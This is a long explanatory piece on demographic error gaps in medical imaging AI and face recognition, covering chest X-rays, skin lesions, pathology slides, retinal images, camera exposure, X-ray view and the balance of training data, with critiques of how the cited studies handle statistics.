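Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays paired with their written reports rather than from disease labels. To look for pneumonia, a user supplies one sentence stating that the patient has it and another stating that the patient doesn't, and the model calculates which is closer to the image. In principle, a model trained without disease labels has less opportunity to pick up labelling errors, though the reports come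 from the same doctors.

The study compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 Stanford X-rays. The reference labels came from radiologists who had looked at the images, so the complaint about software-generated labels doesn't apply. CheXzero matched or outperformed the three radiologists overall, with AUCs between 0.917 and 0.938 on an enlarged central chest area, pleural effusion and lung opacity. But for all three findings, rates of missed disease differed more between patient groups for the model than for the radiologists. If some patients' X-rays were simply harder to read, the radiologists would probably show similar gaps.

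The sample is too small to settle the matter. Black patients make up about 5% of the CheXpert images that Yang's team used. If the test set has the same mix, only about 36 of its 666 images show Black patients, and even fewer show Black patients with any one disease. Yang and colleagues report P values as low as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which a sample this small can't justify. The test presumably compared the 1,000 random resamples that the researchers drew from the data. If so, drawing more resamples would have made the P value even smaller.

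In the much larger Boston dataset, CheXzero had higher underdiagnosis rates for women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40, and even higher rates for Black women. The gap between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 was around 20 percentage points, based on more than 54,000 images.

The PadChest analysis covered 48 findings for which the model had an AUC of at least 0.7. The rate of missed findings differed between men and women by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of them, and between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 by more than 20 points for 45. Results for individual findings are less reliable. The largest gap between the sexes, 24.1 points for multiple nodules, comes from 102 images, and its published margin of error is about 2 points either way. With roughly 50 images of each sex, a more realistic margin would be at least 15 points. The gap between age groups for tracheostomy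 tubes was 100 points, which suggests that one of the groups was tiny.

Training without labels didn't consistently narrow or widen the gaps between demographic groups. CheXzero, which was trained this way, had smaller gaps than a conventional model of similar accuracy on the Boston test set, but generally had larger ones on collections from elsewhere.

General-purpose chatbots allow a cleaner experiment, because researchers can change only a patient's stated race. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 diagnostic puzzles, each in eight versions that differed only in race and sex. With a basic prompt, there were ten significant differences in accuracy, and Black patients had the lower accuracy in four of them. An even split among four racial groups would give 2.5, so this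 is weak evidence that the chatbots do worse for Black patients in particular. When the chatbots were prompted to reason step by step, no significant differences remained.

### Skin

Dermatology studies usually group patients by the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, the palest skin, to type VI, the darkest. In 2022, Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues tested dermatology models on Diverse Dermatology Images, a set of 656 photographs with laboratory-confirmed diagnoses. The models did worse on darker skin and on uncommon diseases, according to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026), and further training on suitable images narrowed the gap. Lotfinia and colleagues later reanalysed the results of dermatologists who took part in the study. The doctors' sensitivity and false positive rates also differed significantly between groups of patients, but their AUCs did not.

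*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (2025) pools results from many studies and reports an AUC 0.07 lower on darker skin. This means the models are worse at telling malignant lesions from benign ones on darker skin, and moving the cut-off would not correct that.

*Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis* (2024) reports that most studies across medical imaging found significant differences between groups, but that one on skin lesions found no clear relationship between accuracy and skin tone. Lotfinia and colleagues built eight models to separate malignant from benign lesions, and none differed significantly by skin type on any measure. Their test set had 2,394 images of the two lightest skin types and 689 of the two darkest. An AUC gap had to reach about 0.074 to count as significant, so the study could easily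 have missed a gap of 0.07, and its null result is compatible with the pooled estimate.

Models also outline lesions less accurately on dark skin, which is a separate task from diagnosing them. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) describes research by Benčević and colleagues in which computer-drawn outlines overlapped much less with the correct ones on dark skin than on light skin.

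All these gaps are small compared with the effect of unfamiliar images. In a 2019 competition, the best program's accuracy, averaged across diagnoses, fell from 82.0% on a familiar benchmark to 58.8% on images chosen to resemble clinical practice more closely. Accuracy and AUC are on different scales, but a 23-point drop across a whole test set suggests that a skin-tone gap measured on tidy benchmark images may be a poor guide to the gap in a clinic.

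### Tissue slides

AI models that read microscope slides of tumour tissue can perform worse on Black patients than on white patients. Researchers did not expect this, because a human reader cannot tell a patient's race from a slide. In 2024, Anurag Vaidya and colleagues trained models on two public collections of slides, mostly from white patients, and tested them on slides from more than 4,300 patients. Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models* reports that the models did better on white patients than on Black patients in all three tasks, with gaps of 3.7% for distinguishing types of breast cancer, 10.9% for types of lung cancer, and 16% for predicting a mutation called IDH1 in glioma, a brain tumour. Larger foundation models reduced the gaps but did not eliminate them.

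The glioma figure calls for caution because some groups in the study were small and another team got a different result on a closely related task. *Artificial-intelligence-based molecular classification of diffuse gliomas using rapid, label-free optical imaging* (2023) describes DeepGlioma, a model that predicts IDH mutations from optical images of brain tissue. Its performance remained high in every racial group and in both sexes, but it missed a larger share of mutations in patients over 55, in whom they are rarer. The two teams used different kinds of image and different patients, so neither result refutes the other. DeepGlioma's performance does indicate that the task does not inherently produce a large racial gap.

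In a broader survey, Shih-Yen Lin and colleagues (2025) ran four pathology models on slides covering 20 types of cancer. Caruso reports in *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples* that performance differed between groups in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. The models had trouble distinguishing types of lung cancer in African American patients and in men, and types of breast cancer in younger patients. The 29% figure depends partly on how large a difference must be to count, since two groups almost never get exactly the same score.

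### Eyes and breasts

Lotfinia and colleagues built eight models to detect glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, from retinal images and tested them on one image from each of 3,000 patients. They found no significant difference by race, ethnicity or sex in AUC, sensitivity or false positive rate. But the test set included only 422 Black, 244 Asian and 104 Hispanic patients, so the AUC gap had to be about 0.08 between racial groups, or 0.10 between Hispanic and other patients, to be significant. All eight models had significant age differences, and the median gap in false positive rate between the best and worst age groups was 42 percentage points.

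The 2024 review, which covered mammography among other fields, found significant group differences in most studies. This general finding doesn't show how large the differences in breast screening are or which women they affect.

### How the specialties compare

These studies use different measures, so no single ranking of the specialties is possible. The table sets the main results side by side.

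| Images | Groups | Difference | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues) | Race and sex together, Boston | 12.2 points in underdiagnosis rate | 36,421 images, some without a recorded race |
| Chest X-rays (Lotfinia and colleagues) | Race, within each hospital | Median of 12 points (Boston) and 6 points (Stanford) in false positives; none significant in AUC | 11,179 and 9,810 patients |
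| Chest X-rays (Yang and colleagues) | Women aged 18 to 40 and over 80 | About 20 points in underdiagnosis rate | More than 54,000 images |
| Skin (*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*) | Lighter and darker skin | 0.07 in AUC | Pooled from several studies |
| Tissue slides (Mass General Brigham) | White and Black patients | 3.7% to 16% in performance | More than 4,300 patients, few in some groups |
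| Retina (Lotfinia and colleagues) | Race | None significant | 3,000 patients, 244 of them Asian |
| Retina (Lotfinia and colleagues) | Age | Median of 42 points in false positives | 3,000 patients, 268 of them over 80 |

Age produces the largest gaps wherever researchers have measured it on a comparable scale. This was also true of the skin models, where the median gap in false positives between age groups was 32 points. Some of this is hard to avoid, because disease is more common in older people and their images may be harder to read. The racial gaps in false positives on chest X-rays are smaller, but they appeared with every network that Lotfinia and colleagues tried, including an untrained one with random settings.

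Error rates in diagnostic imaging differ between groups by smaller ratios than false match rates in face recognition, which can differ a hundredfold. The miss rates for young Hispanic and white patients in Boston, 50% and 30%, have a ratio of about 1.7. But errors are far more common in imaging, and a gap of 20 percentage points means 20 more missed findings for every 100 present. Most of these models are research projects rather than products, and a hospital's own software may do better or worse.

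The largest samples also tend to have the weakest labels. Chest X-ray studies have tens of thousands of test images but mostly rely on software to extract the diagnoses. The Diverse Dermatology Images dataset has laboratory diagnoses but only 656 images. If a model detects about 80% of disease, a test with 50 sick patients in each of two groups measures the gap between them with a margin of error of roughly 16 points, which is too wide to tell a 10-point gap from none. Measuring the gap to within 5 points would take about 500 sick patients in each group. The skin test above had only slightly more patients than that with the two darkest skin types, including healthy ones.

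## Cameras, lighting and X-ray settings

Some of the differences in error rates come from cameras and scanners, which may record some people less clearly than others. Bad photographs of faces mainly cause missed matches. One problem with chest X-rays is that hospitals place patients from some groups in certain positions more often, and position affects how ill a patient appears.

### Exposure and missed matches

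A camera collects light for a fraction of a second, and its software often sets this exposure by the brightness of the whole scene. If the person is in front of a bright window, the software sets a short exposure. Dark skin reflects less light than fair skin, so a dark face may come out nearly black, with little variation in brightness to show the shape of the eyes and nose. A long exposure can turn the brightest areas of fair skin a uniform white. In both cases the network has less detail to compare, so the photograph scores lower against the same person's passport portrait and the system may reject a true match. NIST lists both underexposure and overexposure as causes of false non-matches.

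*Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (Wu, Albiero and colleagues, 2022) measured this loss of detail in 127,319 mugshot-style portraits. On a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), the average brightness of facial skin was 139 for Black men, 144 for Black women, 188 for white men and 191 for white women. In medium-brightness photographs of Black men, pixels differed from the face's average by about 35 levels, compared with 24 in the darkest photographs. Very bright faces also lost detail. Matching generally worked best at a facial brightness between 160 and 205, a range that included about 60% of the photographs of white people, 28% of those of Black women and 24% of those of Black men.

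These figures don't fully separate exposure from skin colour, since a correctly exposed photograph of very dark skin is also dark. The effect on matching was also modest. For Black men, the average scores of matching and non-matching pairs were 9.9 standard deviations apart in photographs of medium brightness and 8.9 in the darkest. Both gaps are wide, so poor exposure probably causes few missed matches in posed portraits. The risk is greater at an unstaffed gate with uneven lighting.

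### The skin reflectance experiment

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) funds tests at a laboratory in Maryland, where volunteers pass through mock checkpoints. *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2019) reports one of these tests, which tried eleven commercial capture systems on 363 volunteers. One leading commercial algorithm did all the matching. The researchers used separate enrollment photographs to estimate how much light each person's skin reflected, and a linear model to distinguish the effect of skin reflectance from the effects of sex, age, height and glasses.

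People with darker skin took longer to process and had lower scores for true matches. Skin reflectance had the largest overall effect of any characteristic, and it predicted the results better than the volunteers' own descriptions of their race. Its effect on scores varied between capture systems and was almost negligible for the most accurate one. Since the matching algorithm was the same throughout, the variation probably came from the photographs. But the experiment measured scores, and a lower score for a true match causes an error only if it falls below the threshold.

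In a later, much larger test by the laboratory, Sirotin and Vemury (2021) analysed 148 combinations of camera and matcher. For each, they built a statistical model that kept only the characteristics that helped predict the combination's scores. Skin lightness remained in 61% of the models and race in 6%, always alongside skin lightness. Sex remained in 46%, but in less than half as many when the reference photographs were taken on the same day, so changes in appearance over time may explain much of the difference between men and women.

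*Assessing variation in human skin tone to inform face recognition system design* (Vemury and Sirotin, 2022) found an effect of skin tone in 85 of 158 combinations. The effect appeared among Black volunteers but not white ones. Skin lightness varies more among people who identify as Black, according to Biometric Update's *Research indicates improved skin tone calibration can raise face biometrics accuracy*. This may explain the result, because greater variation makes an effect easier to detect. The best systems identified more than 98% of people in every group, while the worst had a 10% difference based on skin tone.

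Glasses affected scores even more often, in 96% of the models in the laboratory's 2023 report, according to Biometric Update's *Race, gender bias in matching algorithm remain* (2023). In the laboratory's 2022 test, the systems worked best on people with medium skin tones and made occasional errors on both lighter and darker skin, according to Nextgov's *DHS's Biometric Rally Reveals Strong Capabilities Reliant on Camera Configuration* (2023). The test's technical director told Nextgov that most of the errors came from the cameras, as reported in *DHS tests show facial recognition tech has varied results, but gaining ground* (2023).

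### Height and face detection

A camera fixed at average head height photographs tall people from below and short people from above. The tilt changes the apparent distances between features, and aligning the face afterwards can't fully correct this because a flat image doesn't record depth. NIST gives this as another cause of false non-matches. Sirotin and Vemury found lower scores for taller people in some systems, and for people far from average height in others. Men are taller than women on average, and adults are taller than children, so a badly placed camera can create a difference between groups.

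Dark skin and unusual height can also prevent the software from finding a face. In *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025) tested two kiosks on 624 people while both were being prepared for wider use by travellers. The first kiosk failed to get a usable photograph of 2 people, and the second failed for 44. This time the researchers measured skin lightness with an instrument. After adjusting for age, glasses and head coverings, they estimated that the second kiosk would fail for 8% of people with the darkest skin in the sample and 0.45% of those with the lightest.

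The second kiosk used an old face detector from OpenCV, a popular free software library. When the researchers ran that detector on the first kiosk's photographs, it missed 8.4% of the faces. The estimated failure rate was 24% for the darkest skin, with a standard error of 8 points, and 0.3% for the lightest. Height mattered more for a detector from Dlib, another free library. Its estimated failure rate rose from almost zero for the shortest people to 23% for the tallest, though the standard error for the tallest was 12 points.

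A newer neural network detector found every face in the same 622 photographs. Even so, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.5%, and the rate could be higher among people with very dark skin, who made up only part of the sample. All three detectors did well on carefully taken portraits of the same volunteers. Either better photographs or better software would have prevented most of the failures, so the camera was not the only cause.

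### Why better photographs do little for false matches

False matches happen mainly because two people's faces are similar, so NIST finds them even in pristine images. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020) describe a related effect in which commercial matchers give two strangers higher similarity scores because they are the same sex.

Exposure has some effect on false matches. Wu and colleagues set one threshold for everyone, at which pairs of white men produced about one false match in 10,000 comparisons. With the ArcFace matcher, pairs of dark photographs of Black women produced about one false match in 205 comparisons, and pairs of medium-brightness photographs about one in 306. Better lighting might therefore remove a third of the false matches among the dark pairs. But the rate for medium-brightness pairs of Black women was still 34 times the rate for medium-brightness pairs of white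 men, and 13 times the rate for the most over-exposed pairs of white men.

A commercial matcher gave very different results on the same photographs. Its false match rate for well-lit pairs of Black women was only 2.7 times the rate for white men, and its rate for Black men was 65% lower than for white men. The photographs can't account for such a large change in the ratios. (The company's training data is unknown, and might have included these photographs.)

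### Improving the photograph

The obvious remedy for bad exposure is to set the exposure for the face instead of the whole scene. Wu and colleagues recommend adjusting the lighting for each person until facial brightness falls within their target range, but they did not test this. DHS researchers have filed a patent application for a system that scores a photograph and, if the score is too low, calculates new camera settings, according to Biometric Update's *Shiny skin ruining face biometric data?*.

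The low false non-match rate for Black people in NIST's 2019 mugshot test is indirect evidence that good image capture reduces such errors. In a summary reproduced by Explore AI Ethics (2019), NIST attributes the low rate to a standardized photographic setup designed to produce good images of people of all races, though shorter gaps between photographs may also have contributed.

Quality checks are common, but they may replace one error with another. The second kiosk's own check rejected many photographs, and each rejection counted as a failure to capture. A rejection helps travellers only if the next photograph is better or a member of staff takes over. NIST's summary notes that people at a gate can often fix a false non-match by trying again, but a second attempt under the same light is likely to produce a similar photograph.

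In results DHS published in January 2025, an airport identity check matched more than 99% of white volunteers and 98% of Black volunteers, according to MeriTalk. Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) reports that differences by race and skin tone were not significant. A prototype for the PreCheck lane, which gives approved travellers faster screening, did worse. It captured faces 88% to 97% of the time and had less success with darker skin, so DHS added a manual capture option.

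### The position of a chest X-ray patient

For the best chest X-ray, the patient stands upright and the beam passes from back to front, a view called posteroanterior or PA. *Optimising Chest X-Rays for Image Analysis by Identifying and Removing Confounding Factors* (2022) explains that an anteroposterior (AP) image, taken with the beam passing from front to back, exaggerates the size of the heart. Patients who have AP images also tend to be sicker. A model can therefore learn to associate the PA view with health, and give lower disease scores to PA images whether or not the patient is ill. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes COVID-19 models that took a similar shortcut, learning to recognize the hospital an image came from instead of signs of the disease.

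*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) describes a collection of about 141,000 images in which PA views made up 34% of the images of Hispanic patients, 31% for Black patients, 28% for Asian patients and 24% for white patients. If a model treats PA images as healthier, it will miss more disease in Black and Hispanic patients, as Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found in Boston.

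This difference in views alone would explain only a small part of a large gap, though. Suppose a model misses 20% of disease on AP images and 40% on PA images, and that sick patients have the same mix of views as everyone else in their group. It would miss 26.2% of disease in Black patients and 24.8% in white patients, a gap of 1.4 percentage points, compared with up to 12.2 in the Boston study. The mix may differ more between groups at other hospitals, and side views or other settings could add to the effect.

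A 2024 paper by Lotter in *Nature Communications* linked X-ray settings to missed disease. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites it as finding that settings such as the view contribute heavily to a model's ability to recognize race in X-rays. Lotter also found that reducing the effect of these settings reduced underdiagnosis bias. *RadDiff* (2026) attributes the bias to acquisition settings that make patients of some races look less abnormal. Its own model missed more disease in Asian patients than in white patients, apparently because it relied on misleading context instead of anatomy.

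### Correcting for X-ray settings

One simple correction is to use a separate cut-off for each view. If a model gives lower scores to PA images, a lower cut-off for those images will catch some of the missed disease, and the hospital doesn't need to know anyone's race. *CARE-X* (2026) uses separate cut-offs to detect an enlarged heart and a widened central chest area, because the view changes how large both appear. It tests the method with both the recorded view and the view predicted by the model, since a wrong prediction would apply the wrong cut-off.

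In *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, an analysis of 112,104 X-rays, Yayan (2026) points out that the view may reflect how ill a patient is as well as how staff took the image. If disease is rarer among patients with PA images, lowering the cut-off for those images to catch more of it will produce many false alarms for each extra case found.

Another approach is to remove parts of the image that may reveal the settings. Sutariya and Petersen trained models on Boston X-rays and tested them on 51,627 images from Stanford. The table gives the Stanford results.

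| Change to the image | Overall AUC | Average difference in AUC between racial groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Crop to a box around the lungs | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Mask everything outside the lungs and a margin | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Even out local contrast | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Cropping narrowed the gap slightly with little loss of accuracy, while masking reduced accuracy without narrowing the gap. Cropping also made it harder for a model to recognize patients' race. Evening out the contrast narrowed the gap almost as much without making race harder to recognize, so it isn't clear that cropping helped by hiding race. On the Boston test images, cropping widened the gap from 0.033 to 0.035, but this change could easily be due to chance because each racial group had only 35 positive images per disease. The unaltered images were a demanding comparison because the researchers had already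 excluded side views and used other methods known to reduce bias.

The strength of the beam seems to matter less for differences between men and women. *The Effect of Simulated Dose Reduction on the Performance of Artificial Intelligence* simulated a lower X-ray dose, and the model's outputs changed by an average of 0.006 or less for both sexes. Poor penetration by the beam can still spoil an image. *Quantifying diffuse airspace disease on portable chest radiographs in acute respiratory failure* reported that the AUC of a severity score was 0.83 on well-penetrated images and 0.59 on the others. The lower figure is based on only 84 images, and the true value could be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.80. If poor penetration is more common in some groups, it could add to the gaps between them.

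### Photographs of skin

In a close-up of a mole or rash, skin may fill the whole frame. Automatic exposure usually aims for medium brightness, so it tends to make dark skin too light and pale skin too dark. The camera's software also adjusts colours to compensate for the lighting, and can remove some of the skin's own colour as if it came from the light. These adjustments matter because redness and pigment help to distinguish one skin disease from another. A model trained on photographs from one clinic may therefore do worse on phone pictures from elsewhere, especially for skin tones that were rare in its training images.

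The Maryland face tests provide evidence on how cameras record skin, because researchers there can compare photographs with instrument readings. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (2021) used photographs of 345 people from nine devices. Vemury and Sirotin report that commercial face capture systems do not reproduce skin tone reliably, with errors in colour and exposure. Dermatology studies that judge skin type from photographs may therefore put some patients in the wrong group, which would make any real difference between groups harder to detect.

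Photographers can correct colours by taking a picture of a chart with known colours and adjusting the camera until the recorded values match. But the standard charts leave out very dark skin. The volunteers' facial skin ranged from 23 to 66 on a common lightness scale, while the skin-like patches on the classic chart range from 36 to 65. Vemury and Sirotin propose a chart with patches evenly spaced across the full range of skin tones.

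## Who is in the training data

The most common explanation for unequal error rates is that systems make more errors on groups that are rare in the training data. Many training sets are certainly lopsided. According to *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019), East Asia and India supply only 8% of the data in commonly used face sets, although 44% of the world's people live there. *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020) reports that women make up about 27% of MS1MV2, a standard training set for ArcFace. Researchers usually build these sets from web photographs of well-known people, so the sets have the same mix of people as the news and entertainment pages they come from.

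### What a network learns from few examples

A face matcher learns the features that distinguish the people in its training set. If the set includes 50,000 white men, the network must learn fine differences between their faces to tell them apart. The Federation of American Scientists describes the opposite extreme, a set with a single Black person. The network could recognize that person by dark skin alone, without learning what distinguishes one Black person from another. If it later processed photographs of two Black strangers, their embeddings would be close together and the pair would get a high similarity score. This explanation therefore mainly predicts false matches, the kind of error that differs most between groups.

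A diagnostic model has to recognize the same disease in different bodies. *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches* suggests that a model could mistake features such as breasts for signs of disease. A model trained on few X-rays of women has few examples from which to learn the difference.

### Western and East Asian algorithms

The best-known evidence from face recognition compares algorithms by where they were developed. Phillips, Jiang and colleagues (2011) took 13 entries to a 2006 NIST competition for *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*. They combined the scores of the eight from France, Germany and the United States into one "Western" algorithm, and those of the five from China, Japan and South Korea into an "East Asian" one. Both algorithms compared about 205,000 pairs of photographs of East Asian faces and 3.4 million pairs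 of white faces. Each pair had one studio photograph and one taken in uncontrolled light, such as in a corridor. At the low false match rates that security systems need, the Western algorithm was better at recognizing white faces and the East Asian algorithm was better at recognizing East Asian ones.

A second test used only 40 pairs of each race, matched for sex and age, and measured accuracy across all thresholds. Both algorithms did better on white faces, though the gap was much larger for the Western one. This may be because all the developers had taken part in an earlier competition whose photographs were 70% of white people and 22% of East Asian people, so even the East Asian teams had probably trained on many white faces.

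The training data is a plausible cause of this pattern. People show a similar one, which psychologists trace to the faces a person sees from infancy. But the researchers received finished programs and never saw the training sets, and the algorithms predate modern deep networks. NIST's 2019 finding that some Chinese algorithms had low false match rates on East Asian faces suggests that the effect persisted in newer algorithms, but the companies in that comparison also differ in more than their data.

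### Changing the share of women in chest X-rays

A proper test changes only the training data. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) did this with chest X-rays from the NIH collection in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They trained a DenseNet-121 to detect 14 conditions, using sets in which women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the patients. Each split had 48,568 images, with equal numbers of male and female images for each condition, so differences in disease prevalence between men and women could not explain the results. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits and measured the AUC for men and women separately.

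Models trained only on men had a lower AUC for women than models trained only on women, and the reverse held for men. Even when the rarer sex made up 25% of the training set, its average AUC was significantly lower than with an even split. The pattern also appeared with two other network designs and with the Stanford images. The article charts the AUCs but doesn't state the average loss. Its significance tests treat the 20 splits as independent, although they reuse the same X-rays, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its statistical strength.

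More surprisingly, an even split did not measurably reduce performance for either sex. A model trained on equal numbers of men and women performed about as well on women as one trained on a set of the same size containing only women. Much of what the network learned from men evidently applied to women too.

The sex mix can explain only a limited amount in practice, because women account for 43.5% of the images in the NIH collection and about 40% in Stanford's, much closer to an even split than the 25% at which Larrazabal's team found a loss. Race is far less balanced. A set of Boston X-rays used in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* has 45,102 images of white patients, 13,685 of Black patients, 5,521 of Hispanic patients and 2,452 of Asian patients. Rarity alone can't explain why disease at that hospital was missed more often in Black and Hispanic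 patients than in Asian patients, who had the fewest images.

### Equal numbers, unequal accuracy

Similar experiments in face recognition have had less encouraging results for balanced training data. In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) trained 42 networks, using three training methods and seven mixes of men and women from each of two photograph collections. The networks trained on equal numbers of men and women were more accurate on men in 22 of 24 comparisons. Accuracy was higher for women in one of the other two and tied in the last, where the network failed on almost everybody.

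The table gives results for the most accurate combination of method and collection, tested on mugshots of white people. Every training set had about 22,500 people and 1.9 million images. Accuracy is the share of true matches the system accepts at a false match rate of 0.001%.

| Women in the training set | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women | Men's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.50% | 94.94% | 4.56 |
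| 25% | 99.21% | 96.51% | 2.70 |
| 50% | 99.24% | 97.45% | 1.79 |
| 75% | 98.59% | 97.57% | 1.02 |
| 100% | 90.91% | 97.71% | −6.80 |

The share of women in the training set affects how often the system misses women's true matches. With no women in the set, it missed 5.1% of them, about twice as many as with an even split. But most of the benefit came from the first women added, and with equal numbers the system still missed more than three times as many true matches for women as for men. The smallest gap came from a set that was 75% female. (The paper's abstract says it came from a mostly male set, but the tables and conclusion show the opposite.) The gap was smaller than with an even split mostly because men's results worsened by 0.65 points, while women's improved by only 0.12.

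The easiest way to balance a training set is to discard photographs of the larger group, but this can lower accuracy for both groups. With the same method and collection, training on the full set, which had far more men than women, gave 99.39% accuracy for women on the white mugshots. When the researchers removed enough men to equalize the numbers, accuracy for women fell to 99.09%, even though the number of women in the set had not changed.

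*Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues, 2021) compared training sets with 89 different racial mixes. Each set had 18 photographs each of 5,000 people, drawn from four groups that the dataset labels African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. When the four groups had equal shares, accuracy ranged from 71.7% on African faces to 80.7% on Caucasian faces. When the African share was 30% and the other three groups split the rest equally, the range narrowed from 9.0 to 7.6 points, and average accuracy stayed at 74.8%. The variance between the four accuracies, the paper's measure of bias, fell from 13.5 to 8.2.

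This is good evidence that equal shares aren't automatically the fairest, but poor evidence for a 30% rule. Even two nearly identical mixes, with 26.7% and 28.3% African faces, had different variances (10.4 and 12.2). With 89 mixes to choose from, some would probably beat the equal one by chance.

### The trouble with BUPT-Balancedface

Gwilliam and colleagues also trained networks on faces of one race at a time and repeated each training run five times, which makes these results more reliable. The table shows the accuracy of ArcFace networks.

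| Faces in training | African test faces | Asian test faces | White test faces | Indian test faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 85.5% | 75.0% | 82.4% | 80.9% |
| Asian | 58.6% | 71.8% | 68.7% | 66.5% |
| White | 71.5% | 76.4% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Indian | 61.2% | 68.5% | 73.7% | 75.8% |

Training on the same group worked best for African and white faces, as the usual explanation predicts, but not for Asian and Indian faces. A network trained only on white faces recognized Asian faces better than one trained only on Asian faces.

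The photographs themselves are a likely reason. The training images came from BUPT-Balancedface, a collection of 1.3 million pictures of 28,000 celebrities, built to have 7,000 people of each race. Gwilliam and colleagues measured how much of each picture the face filled. The African and white training images resembled the test images, but many of the Asian and Indian ones were much tighter close-ups. Training on close-ups gives a network fewer examples of the smaller faces in the test. The Indian group also had about 50,000 fewer images than the Asian or white group. The researchers doubt that face size explains everything, because if it did, an even split between African and white faces should have been the fairest mix, but another mix was fairer.

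Cropping every face to the same size would remove this difference, but a collection can be uneven in many other ways. Wu and Bowyer (2023), in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, found that three collections with balanced numbers of people or images varied widely in brightness, head position and image quality. They then built a test set from good, mostly frontal photographs of medium brightness and removed many mislabelled identities. The false match rate for Asian women was 53 times the rate for white men on an existing balanced test set and 16 times on the new one. For Black women, the ratio fell only from 36 to 30. Bad photographs and labels had apparently inflated the ratio for Asian women much more than the ratio for Black women.

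### Hair, beards and make-up

Balancing the training data also doesn't remove differences in how much of the face a photograph shows. Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, used software to mark which pixels in a photograph showed the face. Women's photographs had fewer face pixels on average, because women's faces are smaller and long hair often covers the ears and the sides of the face. The researchers masked the outer part of every picture and paired each woman with the man whose visible face area overlapped most with hers. In the mugshots, women's false non-match rate fell to about the same level as men's or slightly below it. The researchers did not retrain the matchers, one of which was trained on the mostly male MS1MV2 dataset.

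Make-up changes a person's appearance between photographs, so it can also cause missed matches. When the researchers equalized the shares of men and women wearing it, women's results improved further on the mugshots of white people. In a collection of web photographs of Asian celebrities, women still had more missed matches than men, but the gap shrank.

None of this removed the difference in false matches. The 2021 study suggests that women's faces are more alike than men's, but Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, argue that facial hair also helps software tell different men apart. A bearded man and a clean-shaven one look less alike than two clean-shaven men do, and software classified 70% of the mugshots of white men and 90% of those of Black men as having facial hair. Beards may also explain why the network in the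 earlier table did so badly on men when it was trained only on women, since its training images included almost no beards.

Bhatta and colleagues removed bald and bearded men from the test, then paired women and men whose hair covered nearly the same part of the picture. With one matcher, this shrank the gap between Black women's and Black men's average scores for pairs of strangers from 0.51 standard deviations to 0.13. With a second matcher, trained on equal numbers of men and women, the gap fell from 0.41 to 0.09. Hairstyle therefore accounted for more of the difference than the training mix did. Among white people, the first matcher's gap fell only from 0.25 to 0.19, which could be partly chance.

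These comparisons used a small and unusual part of the data. The test on Black people kept 2,127 of 56,245 photographs of men. When checked, the software that detected facial hair wrongly classified 68 of 100 clean-shaven Black men as having some. Web photographs also gave different results. When Wu and Bowyer matched the visible face area in their collection, the gap in strangers' scores shrank for Black people but grew for white and Indian people, though the gap for white people had been tiny. Hairstyle is a convincing cause of the sex difference in mugshots, but a less convincing one elsewhere.

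Knowing the cause doesn't help a woman at a passport gate, because matching hairstyles changes the test but not the software. An operator can ask travellers to pull their hair back, which should reduce missed matches. Asking men to shave would not be sensible, because it would close the gap in false match rates by raising the men's rate to the women's level.

### New photographs and extra weight

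The most direct remedy is to collect more images of people the training set lacks. Microsoft's correction of its sex classifier after *Gender Shades* suggests that this can work quickly when a group is badly under-represented. Gwilliam and colleagues compared two ways of adding the same number of photographs of people of one race. In all but one of the combinations they tested, adding five photographs of each of 2,500 people already in the set raised accuracy more than adding ten photographs of each of 1,250 new people. Their starting set had only ten images per person, so the advantage may not hold for larger collections.

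In medicine, privacy rules and hospital policies make it hard to pool scans, and rare diseases in small groups may produce only a few images a year. Developers can instead reuse the images they have, by showing the network the rare group's images more often (oversampling) or giving errors on them more weight. Neither method adds new people, so the network may memorize the few it has. In skin-image experiments, oversampling improved accuracy and slightly narrowed the gap between the sexes (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2024, *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*).

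### Synthetic images

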